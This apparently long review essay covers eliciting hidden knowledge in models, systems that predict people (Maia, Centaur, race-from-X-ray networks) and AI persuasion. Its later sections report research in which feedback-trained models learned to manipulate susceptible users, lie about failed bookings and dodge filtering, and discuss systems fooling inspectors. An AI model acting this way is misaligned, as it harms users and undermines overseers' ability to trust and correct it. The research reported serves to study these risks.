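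Researchers can also limit how much a model can learn from training by updating only a few of its weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it.

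One hundred 32-bit weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, about as much as 400 letters of plain text. That is too little space for training to have stored a large body of new facts, but the model could still have learned a short rule.

### Relearning what a model has forgotten

Developers sometimes use a process called unlearning to make a model lose knowledge, for instance about dangerous materials, by training it until it no longer gives the right answers. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tested several unlearning methods on information that models had learned in pre-training. When unlearning had left the model's other abilities intact, further training recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every method tested. The methods had mostly hidden the information instead of removing it.

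This kind of test works only if the new examples do not contain the forgotten answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) therefore defines the training examples and the forgotten material as separate sets. It also found that examples with a similar sentence structure restored more of the forgotten material than examples on the same topic. An auditor who chose examples only by topic might wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

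Even training on unrelated examples can restore erased knowledge. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a logical clause from a network and then trained it on other clauses. The erased clause could re-emerge, and the weights changed almost entirely along the direction in which the erasure had moved them. The new examples did not contain the clause, so the network must have kept some trace of it.

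Models can also forget simply because they train on something else. Plantinga and colleagues imitated adoption by training speech-recognition models first on German and then only on French. Accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, hardly better than the 25.4% a model scored when given shuffled audio. But when trained on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models previously trained only on French.

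Some of this advantage might have come from knowing any second language. The researchers tested this with models that had started with English before switching to French. The models that had started with German needed 12.8% fewer steps than these, so most of the savings came from German itself.

The models' advantage in relearning German depended mostly on their earliest layers, which process basic features of sound. Much of it disappeared when the researchers swapped in the early layers of a French-only model. Faster relearning shows that something useful remains, but it may be only a small part of the original knowledge.

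Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings for single facts. The facts were invented, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", so the model could not have met them in pre-training. Zhou gave copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights different histories:

- One copy learned the fact.
- A control copy read about Myrorak and about zoridium, but never in connection with each other.
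- Another copy learned a wrong element for Myrorak.

Zhou then trained all the copies on other invented facts until the first copy had partly forgotten its own. When Zhou taught them the correct fact, the copy that had learned it before needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the control, or roughly 18% of the four or so updates that a completely new fact took. The copy with the wrong answer had no advantage over the control, which suggests that practice with questions about Myrorak's element was not enough to speed up learning.

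The first copy had not completely forgotten the fact, so it also had a head start in relearning it. Its advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start. The result comes from one small model, and the savings amount to less than one update.

Savings of 14% or 18% are a much smaller effect than the recovery of a locked ability from four examples. An examiner who knew only that a model had learned a fact in three updates could not tell whether the model had known it before, because some facts are easier to learn than others. She would also need a control like Zhou's.

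### Other reasons for learning quickly

A model may appear to learn an ability when it has only learned how to present its answers. Suppose the correct reply is "The answer is yes". At first, the model's loss might be 9 bits on the opening words and 1 bit on "yes". After two examples, it predicts the opening words almost perfectly, so the total loss drops by nearly 90%, although the model is still guessing between yes and no. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the words that contain the answer. An examiner can also teach the format beforehand with questions on another subject.

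Learning the format can also hide the rise in information per example that a new ability should produce. The average starts high while the model learns the format, then falls. If the examiner stops training at that point, the curve looks like that of a model in which training unlocked an existing ability. With more training, the average might rise again as the model learns the task itself.

A capable model may also learn a new task quickly by drawing on general skills, as a good pianist might learn a tune in minutes without having heard it before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour that it would not have produced by itself. A larger model might therefore seem to have had more hidden knowledge than a smaller one when it only learns faster.

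Arbitrary facts reduce this problem, because general skill does not help much in guessing them. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) used medical terms paired with their identifiers in a standard catalogue. For some terms, the model held the correct identifier but did not reliably produce it as its most likely answer. This hidden knowledge was the strongest predictor of how fast the model learned a pair. The researchers suggest that training only had to raise the probability of an answer the model already rated as plausible, though they call this interpretation speculative.

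Sometimes one example is enough to reveal a simple rule. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8. If "yes" is correct, the loss is 3 bits, and the model can now answer every later question correctly because only one rule remains, even though it did not know the rule beforehand.

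Donoway and colleagues use a similar case to explain how a few examples can unlock an ability. The model may only need to find out which of its existing skills to use. The calculation gives the same number of bits whether the eight rules are skills the model has practised or guesses it has just made, so we can't tell from that number which they are.

### When learning is slow

A model may also learn slowly even when it already has the information. Whitney and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message that contains the enemy's plan but may take an enormous amount of computation to read without the key. Similarly, a network may hold a regularity in a form that a few training steps cannot connect to its answers.

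Another example in the paper shows that the number of training examples can change the conclusion. A learner has to say whether the number of ones in certain secret positions of a row of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even. It receives either the complete row or just a hint that is right 80% of the time. After ten examples, the learner with the hint does better, because the other has not worked out which positions matter. After somewhat more than 100 examples, the learner with the complete row can identify those positions exactly and make no more mistakes, while the learner with the hint is still right only 80% of the time.

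The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained classifiers to identify parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, the early language model that Hewitt and Liang had used to test probes. With 461 examples, the lowest layer had the shortest code length, at 885 compared with 1,009 for the layer above. With 474,838 examples, the order reversed and the layer above had a code length only 57% that of the lowest layer, so a comparison based on just 461 examples would have picked the wrong layer.

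Poor examples can slow learning too. Greenblatt and colleagues could not restore the full ability with demonstrations from a weaker model, however many they used. Slow learning is therefore only weak evidence that knowledge is absent. In ArticulateRules, GPT-3 failed to state most of its rules, even after training on correct explanations of other rules. It may have had no rule that could be stated, or the training may have failed to elicit it.

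### Controls for the till model

The examiner can test whether her examples drew out knowledge the model already had or taught it something new, because a shop's records contain many unrelated regularities. For example, soup might sell best on Mondays and batteries in the first week of the month. She writes questions about 40 of these regularities, fine-tunes the till model on the correct answers for ten, and tests it on the other 30.

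She must choose these 30 held-out topics carefully. If a training question is about coffee at 2.99, a test question about tea at 3.99 would be a poor choice, because the model could apply what it had just learned about coffee. A question about which day soup sells best would be better, because the model could not work out the answer from coffee prices. Plunkett and colleagues used a similar test when they trained models to report the preferences of half their characters and then asked about the rest.

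The model might still guess some held-out answers from common sense, so the examiner needs a matched model, trained in the same way but without the relevant data. She can make one by changing the till records before training. She keeps the ten regularities in her training questions but alters the other 30, so that soup, for example, now sells best on Thursdays. Both models then learn from the same ten correct answers.

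If the original model answers "Monday" and the matched one answers "Thursday", the ten examples, the question format and general ability cannot explain the difference, so the knowledge must have come from the records. If both models answer "Monday", they are probably guessing or relying on something else they have in common.

As a further control, the examiner trains another copy of the original model on the same ten questions with randomly assigned answers, much as Hewitt and Liang used random tags to test probes. This copy sees the same format and vocabulary, but not the correct pairing of questions and answers. Donoway and colleagues report that excess description length falls to nearly zero when labels are scrambled, as it should if the measure counts only information that generalizes.

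However, a copy trained on scrambled answers may also improve on the held-out questions. Training on unrelated clauses restored an erased one, and training on the weak model's answers partly undid some of Greenblatt's locks. If scrambled answers help the original till model but not the matched one, the training has probably unlocked existing competence without teaching any correct answers. The examiner needs both the scrambled answers and the matched model to detect this.

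Matched models are much harder to make for large language models, because developers would have to repeat the pre-training while leaving out every passage that might contain the knowledge. Researchers can use smaller models or invented facts instead, as Zhou did, but the results may not apply to knowledge that a large model learned from millions of texts.

Even with good controls, the examiner learns only what the till model can say after training. The model may have worked out the answer when asked, as it might with a leading question, by comparing its forecasts for different days and reporting the highest.

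## Systems that predict people without a stated psychology

The till model's only evidence about shoppers is what they bought, but because it is a language model, an examiner can question it or train it to answer. Other systems that learn from records of people do not produce language, so an examiner can only change their inputs and see how their predictions change.

### Predicting a chess player's next move

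*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a neural network that predicts which move a human player will make in a given chess position. The researchers trained nine versions, each on 12 million games from the website Lichess between players in a single band of skill ratings. The bands ran from 1100 to 1900, and the average rating on the site was 1525.

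The test compared Maia with Stockfish and Leela, two programs designed to win. It left out openings, which players often know by heart, and moves made when a player was almost out of time.

| System | Best accuracy at predicting human moves | Rating of the players it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1100-rated players | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia trained on 1500-rated players | 52.2% | 1700 |
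| Maia trained on 1900-rated players | 52.9% | 1900 |
| Leela (strongest version tested) | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Stockfish (strongest version tested) | 41.1% | 1900 |

No system could reach 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position.

Maia has learned how people at a certain level play, which is different from playing good chess badly. When the researchers weakened Stockfish by limiting how far ahead it could look, it still matched strong players better than weak ones. When they let Maia look ahead, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Maia's lead over Leela was about the same whether or not a position had one obviously good move, so it did not come only from easy cases. Maia was also nearly always better at predicting people's serious mistakes. (A separate network predicts whether a player is about to make one.)

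Maia outputs only a move and an estimate of who will win, so an examiner has to question it by giving it positions. Suppose she sets up 1,000 positions in which a bishop attacks the player's queen from a far corner, then makes copies with the bishop much closer. If the 1100 version often predicts that the player will ignore the distant attack but respond to the near one, she has found that weaker players tend to overlook distant threats.

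She would have to compare several versions to find out how this changes with skill, because each network was trained on players from only one skill band. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a successor that covers all skill levels in a single network. In that network, a single internal cause could in principle produce the whole pattern, as Davies's criterion requires.

### Recognising race in X-rays

An examiner can guess what kind of regularity to look for with Maia, but even experts had no good guess for networks that predict race from medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained such networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They measured how often a network gave a patient from a group a higher score for that group than it gave a patient from outside it. Chance would give 0.5. For chest X-rays, the figure was above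 0.9, even when the images came from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

Radiologists generally believed that nobody could identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya and colleagues did not report formally testing them. Yang, Liu and colleagues later asked three experienced radiologists to judge 480 chest X-rays (*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, 2025). The radiologists identified race barely better than chance. A probe on a chest X-ray model scored 0.78 at recognising Black patients, although the model's training had not included race labels. The comparison favoured the probe, because the researchers trained it for this task and gave the radiologists no practice.

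Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find the cue by elimination. Body-mass index alone predicted race with a score of 0.55, diagnoses alone with at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and build together with 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which are mostly bone, made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an image as with the whole. They even did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

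These tests mostly removed one candidate at a time. A network that relies on many weak cues can lose any one of them and still do well, just as Claude could have reached "Austin" by its direct route with the Texas features suppressed. The researchers accept that a combination of features might be partly responsible, but they could not identify one that explained the results.

Later studies have suggested some cues that AI models may use to recognize race in chest x-rays. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that the technical settings used to take and process the images affect the predictions. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) identified bones, the position of the collarbone and the upper lungs as possible cues.

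*RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a classifier had confidently labelled White with ones it had confidently labelled Asian, using a system that describes in English how two sets of images differ. Many of the differences it described concerned medical devices, such as where a breathing tube ended, and reflected hospital practice more than anatomy. But the classifier may ignore these differences. To show that it uses the tubes, someone would have to move them in the images and see whether the labels change. The descriptions may also be wrong, since the system's first answer was right only 47% of the time on a test with known differences.

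The cues probably vary with the type of image. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that cropping heart scans tightly around the heart reduced race prediction almost to chance, so the useful information was mostly outside that area. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate and seemed to depend on known differences between the patient groups.

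The cues that classifiers use may also depend on the country. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applied classifiers trained on American chest X-rays to images from abroad. Predictions of age and sex carried over well, but the predicted mix of races was far from census figures. This suggests that the classifiers had learned something about American patients or hospitals that does not hold elsewhere, though the evidence is indirect because a hospital's patients may not resemble the national population.

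### What a chat model registers about its user

A chat model may also infer traits of its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained linear probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion weights. For each attribute, the researchers used 2,400 to 4,500 synthetic conversations on at least 100 topics.

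The regularity is presumably that people of different ages or backgrounds write differently and ask about different things. Synthetic conversations may exaggerate these differences. If the invented teenagers often mention homework, the probe may detect homework rather than age, although a wide range of topics makes that less likely. As with any probe, a high score would not show that the model uses the information when it gives advice.

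Unlike an X-ray classifier, this system can answer "How old do you think this user is?" If it answers badly, any of the five explanations for the till model's wrong answer could apply, including that the developers trained it not to guess. A correct answer is ambiguous too, because the model may work out the user's age only when asked. The examiner should therefore record the activations before asking.

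The difference affects how to interpret a failure. A chat model that registers a user's age but answers incorrectly when asked about it shows a dissociation. An X-ray classifier that cannot name the cue it uses has not failed a test, because it has no output in which it could name the cue.

### Centaur's predictions in new experiments

Centaur is the broadest attempt so far to predict people from their choices. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 160 psychology experiments written out in English, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The fine-tuning trained the model to predict only these choices, so it did not learn to write instructions or explain anyone's behaviour.

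The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another offered three options where a similar training task had two. A third used logic problems, a subject they had left out of the training. They reported the average loss, measured with natural logarithms, and e^(−loss) converts it into the probability that a model typically gave to a person's actual choice:

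| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Psychologists' model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur did best in every row. The psychologists' model did poorly with three options partly because the researchers had fitted it to the two-option task. Like people, Centaur had trouble predicting machines. In a game in which people had to predict another player's moves, its predictions were 64% accurate when the other player was human and 35% when it was a machine.

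### Putting one of Centaur's regularities into words

In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts liked them. Some experts were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's opinion only to break a tie.

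This rule predicted choices better than the strategies psychologists had considered, but much worse than Centaur did. The researchers therefore looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = w × (number of positive ratings) + (1 − w) × (ratings weighted by expert).

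In the second part, the four experts count for 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and the two least reliable experts like product B. The strict rule chooses B because two experts like it and only one likes A. With w = 0.25, A scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1, and B scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.375 ≈ 0.78, so A wins. The new formula matched Centaur's accuracy, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

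People and a second model put this regularity into words, using Centaur only to find where to look. In Quine's terms, the formula fits Centaur's predictions, but nobody has shown that it guides them.

Centaur can still write sentences, so an examiner could ask it directly how people weigh expert ratings. But Llama was already trained on a lot of text about psychology, and Centaur might just repeat it, so the examiner should also ask the original Llama model. If both give the same answer, that answer probably didn't come from training on the 10 million choices.

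### Repeating the last choice

Good predictions may require very little understanding of people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which one of two buttons usually pays out for the first 50 turns and the other usually pays out afterwards. A player who notices the change will soon switch buttons. A program that always predicts that people will repeat their last choice will be wrong about the switch but right on nearly every other turn.

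Suppose a player switches exactly once in 100 turns. A program that expects a repeat with probability 98/99 has an average loss of about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing. If the same program plays the game by repeating its own last choice with that probability, it still switches once per game on average, but at random times unrelated to the payouts. In about 37% of games, (98/99)⁹⁹, it never switches.

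Namazova and colleagues therefore had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices added to the prompt. Centaur adapted only weakly when the better button changed, and in some games not at all. The original Llama model adapted more normally but predicted choices less well. The choices in this game's prediction test came from a learning formula, not from people. On a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur kept following outdated rules more often than people do.

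In a third task, people explore more when they have more turns left to benefit from what they find. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that when Centaur played the same task, it explored much as people do and earned similar rewards. Different measures may partly explain the disagreement. Binz and colleagues summarised each game by its rewards and an estimated bonus for exploring, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how often the better option was chosen.

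### Removing parts of the prompt

Researchers can test whether a model relies on past choices by deleting everything else from the prompt. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe two earlier studies of this kind, one by Xie and Zhu and one by Liu and Ding, each covering four experiments. The researchers reported that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the prompt contained only past choices or lacked the task instructions.

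Oh and Gobet extended the test to 27 experiments, using eight smaller models that they had trained on Centaur's data. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

retention = (ln k − loss with the altered prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from guessing. With two options, ln k is 0.693. If the loss rises from 0.443 to 0.483, retention is 0.21 / 0.25 = 0.84.

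| Prompt | Average retention |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| With vague words such as "a shape" in place of what people saw and the results they got | −0.12 |
| Past choices only | −0.26 |

The models could mostly do without instructions, but they needed information about what people had seen and what had happened. Simply repeating the last choice cannot explain this need.

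However, a negative score means the models did worse than guessing. A model that only lacked information could have given every option the same probability and scored zero, so the strange prompts must also have misled these models. The test shows what the models relied on, but not how well past choices alone could predict people. To measure that, the researchers would have to train a new model on only past choices.

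Other results from the same study support a modest view. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, which suggests that those predictions do not require a large model. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat the best ordinary model not trained on human choices. Larger models generalised better to new experiments, so Centaur itself may do better than these models.

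### What would count as a model of a mind

Some critics think no amount of accuracy would make Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that the same method would probably work on any data with statistical regularities. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur does only one task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about a participant. Both are fair objections to calling Centaur a theory, but they don't settle what it has learned, since continuing a story well might require keeping track of what its characters know.

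A system arguably models a mind, in a minimal sense, if it has internal states that represent what a person has seen, believes or wants, and uses them together to predict what she will do. Average accuracy is a poor test of this, because most choices are easy to predict without such states. A better test uses cases where a surface pattern and the person's state of mind lead to different predictions.

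In the game with two buttons, the examiner could first score only the turns on which people switched. She could then add a sentence to the prompt saying that the screen went blank before the participant saw the last result. The result would still be in the text, but the participant could not react to it. If the model predicts a switch anyway, it is responding to the words about the result. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it predicted that Emily's neighbour would avoid a snake that only the reader knew about. The examiner could also change the instructions so that the lowest total wins, to check whether the model still predicts that people will chase rewards.

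A model that passed might have learned each of these cases separately, so the examiner would also want to examine its internal states. Suppose she finds a state that seems to represent which button the participant thinks is better, and changes it to represent the other button. If the model then changes its predictions of both what the participant will choose and what the participant will say when asked which button pays more, both predictions probably depend on that state. If only the predicted choice changes, the state may represent only the next button press.

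Most of these tests cannot be run on Maia. It receives the board and the last few moves but nothing about what the player noticed, so the examiner cannot specify a player whose beliefs differ from the actual position. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind people's moves. When Maia predicts that a weak player will miss the distant bishop, it may be relying on which moves usually follow such positions, without representing the player at all.

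## Whether influencing people requires psychology that can be stated

Maia can predict people's chess moves without describing how they think. If a system like this could also influence people, nobody could judge the danger by asking it what it knows about them. One proposed precaution against manipulation is to keep AI from learning about people at all.

### Building AI without models of people

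Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, suggested that safety researchers put more work into very capable future AI that does its job without modelling humans. By a human model they meant anything a system learns to predict or imitate human preferences, approval or thinking. Such a model would help a system hide its activities from its overseers or manipulate them, because the system could work out what they get wrong or overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant also thought that a small change, such as a software bug, could turn a system that models people well into one that manipulates them.

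Another of their reasons is that inspection can become less reliable when an AI system learns what inspectors like. Suppose a system designs transport networks for a city, and 60 of its 100 designs are good. Inspectors approve 90% of the good designs and 20% of the bad ones, so 54 of the 62 approved designs, or 87%, are good. If the system has learned what inspectors like, it might get 80% of its bad designs approved. Inspectors would then approve 54 good designs and 32 bad ones, and only 63% of the approved designs would be good.

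Kumar and Garrabrant admitted that human models are hard to avoid. A transport network is for people, so a description of the task of designing one already contains information about them, and even puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Inspectors can also cause the problem if they keep adjusting a system until its designs look right, because they may end up selecting designs that fool them, although Kumar and Garrabrant expected this pressure to be weaker.

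Their definition covers tacit models, since one of their examples is a network that only predicts whether people will approve of an outcome. Removing only the psychology and marketing textbooks from the training data could fail, because a program can use the till model's forecasts to set prices even if that model was trained on no text about marketing.

### The argument that tacit models are enough

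The case against relying on this weaker precaution has three premises:

1. To steer someone, a system needs only a mapping from its possible actions to that person's likely responses.
2. A system can learn such a mapping from records of behaviour or from feedback.
3. Optimisation will exploit whatever works in the mapping, even if nothing in the system states why it works.

Written as a formula, the system chooses the action a that maximises

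sum over responses r of P(r | h, a) × V(r),

where h is what has happened so far, P is the probability of each response and V is how much the response is worth to the system's goal. The formula has no term for a reason.

The first premise is true only if the mapping describes what happens when the system acts. Suppose the grocer has charged 2.99 for coffee only in the week before Christmas. The till model could predict those sales accurately, but a program that used it to set the price in March would sell less coffee than the model predicted. The accuracy of Maia or Centaur is therefore not enough to show that either could influence anyone. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting data in which the actions varied at random.

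A system may be able to influence people without data on how they respond to its actions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports experiments in which researchers computed faint changes to pictures that made neural networks misclassify them, then showed the pictures to people. In one experiment, people chose the answer that the changes favoured 52% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A network that the researchers had no direct access to when computing the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was real but tiny, so fitting a system to data on how people respond is still very useful.

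### Steering real participants

The strongest evidence with real people comes from Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a small network to imitate people's choices in a simple task. They then trained a second network, the adversary, on this imitation, rewarding the adversary whenever the imitation did what they wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

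In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face whenever their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

The researchers fitted the imitation to the choices of 484 people. The adversary then got 157 new participants to choose the target 70% of the time. It mostly placed the target's payouts where people were likely to find them and the other square's payouts where they were unlikely to. For example, some people tended to go back to the target after trying the other square without success, and the adversary put a payout on the other square just as they left it.

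These tactics were adapted to the learner the adversary had trained against. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from past rewards. When the adversaries swapped opponents, the one trained against Q-learning achieved only 58.1% against the imitation of people, and the one trained on the imitation achieved 55.2% against Q-learning.

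The second task tested self-control. Participants had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the order of the shapes and received no information about the participant. It placed more rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

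The third task, a trust game, looks most like manipulation. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns a share of the tripled amount. The adversary played the trustee against human investors. When the researchers rewarded it for its own earnings, it repaid generously at first, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

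The same method could make the game fairer. When the researchers rewarded the adversary for equal earnings, the gap between the players shrank. If an investor sent 10 units, the adversary would return about 10 of the resulting 30, which left each player with about 20.

A person who played like the first adversary might say that he had won the investors' trust and then exploited it, but the adversary had no language to say this in. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that the network that imitated the investors, and later kept track of them during the game, had only three cells, or memory units. For these tasks, then, all three premises hold with real people. But the tasks gave people very few options, and each payout in the first one was worth a cent.

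Psychology that can be stated worked about as well on the first task. The task comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* to compare psychological principles with quantitative models of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the principle that people are drawn to regularity. The entry's algorithm placed payouts on the target in a regular pattern, with slowly lengthening gaps, and broke off the pattern if the participant strayed. Participants chose the target 69.8% of the time.

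Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm beat every other entry, whereas Loewenstein reports in *Towards Choice Engineering* that quantitative models were the most effective. The competition had one track for schedules fixed in advance and another for algorithms that reacted to the participant, so the two claims may rest on different comparisons. The learned adversary and the stated principle had nearly the same effect, although in separate experiments. A stated principle may let designers start without first fitting a network to data from hundreds of people.

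### Optimising against simulated users

Researchers cannot ethically let a system practise seriously harmful influence on real people. They can instead use simulated users, which are programs that respond as the researchers think people might. These experiments show how optimisation exploits a weakness in the simulated users, but not whether real people have that weakness.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated people who choose items from a feed. A user's engagement with an item was u·x, where u represents the user's preferences and x the item, so it was high when the two matched. What the feed showed also changed the preferences. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction:

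| How the chosen items score | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By the users' original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender had no instruction to change users' tastes, but it got more engagement by driving their preferences towards one region, where their choices were more predictable and so easier to satisfy. The items users ended up choosing were worth nothing to them by the preferences they had started with.

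Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender on a network that had learned to predict users from past interactions. When they tested the recommender on the original simulated users, it scored 6.40 by current preferences and −1.24 by original ones, so the network was good enough to train a recommender that shifts users' preferences. However, the network relied on a correct assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The researchers had also designed the users so that shifting their preferences would raise the recommender's score, and they note that this may not be true in real settings.

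In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by language models. In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and susceptible users rated it highly if it encouraged a harmful wish, such as taking drugs. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice.

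This kind of targeting is hard to notice. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored about the same as before. Filtering the training data could also change the tactic instead of removing it. In another setting, a model learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

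When Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out private reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. It had learned to give those replies from ratings, so its stated reasons are poor evidence of what caused them. But the model could state some of what it knew, because in some cases its reasoning correctly mentioned the traits that set susceptible users apart. It had read plenty about human weakness before this training, so the experiment does not show that a model can learn manipulation from ratings alone.

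The simulated users may be unrealistic, but the result matters even if only a few real people resemble them. In a service with a million users, 2% is 20,000 people. The result also affects the proposal to build AI without human models, because developers would have to withhold users' ratings as well as text about people. Overseers' corrections are also feedback, from which a system can learn what the overseers will accept.

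### Where tacit skill may fall short

An adversary that learned from records may fail in situations those records do not cover, and it can cause such situations itself by pushing people into states they seldom reach on their own. Dezfouli and colleagues call this a risk for their method. Their first adversary got the imitation to choose the target 76.4% of the time and real participants 70% of the time, although differences between those participants and the people in the records might also explain the gap.

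A stated principle is easier to apply to a new problem. Someone who believes that people like regularity can try to use that belief in a shop, a lesson or a game, whereas the adversary can only assign payouts to two squares. The adversary's competence has the inferential isolation that Stich and Evans described in tacit states, so it may influence people strongly in one task and not at all in others.

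Learning from feedback also takes many attempts. Suppose one message persuades 10% of its readers and another persuades 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a system would have to try each message on about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800 people.

A popular chatbot could do this in a day, but a system trying to deceive one particular official would not have that opportunity and might not get a second attempt if the first failed.

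Long deceptions seem to need more flexibility, because a swindler has to remember what each victim believes and notice when a new fact threatens the story. The trust game lasted ten rounds, but every game had the same form, and the adversary could practise it as often as necessary. Williams and colleagues found that training language models over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful than training over one or two steps. They blamed their training method, so better methods might remove this limit.

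None of this shows that a system must be able to state the psychology it uses. It could keep track of people's beliefs in its activations and reason with them, yet be unable to describe them when asked. Flexible deception requires a model of people that is richer than a mapping for one task, but that model might still be tacit. In a language model, however, knowledge available for many uses is probably easier to draw out in words than knowledge tied to a single output.

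### How far current models move people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used models that can both talk about psychology and apply it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI models and people argue for British policies in text conversations with strangers. They measured how much more the strangers agreed afterwards than people who had chatted about a neutral subject:

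| Persuader | Increase in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

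The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from supplying more information, which does not require much insight into the listener. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

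Argyle and colleagues (2025) also found little benefit from modelling the individual. Neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive conversations were much more persuasive than a single generic message from an AI model.

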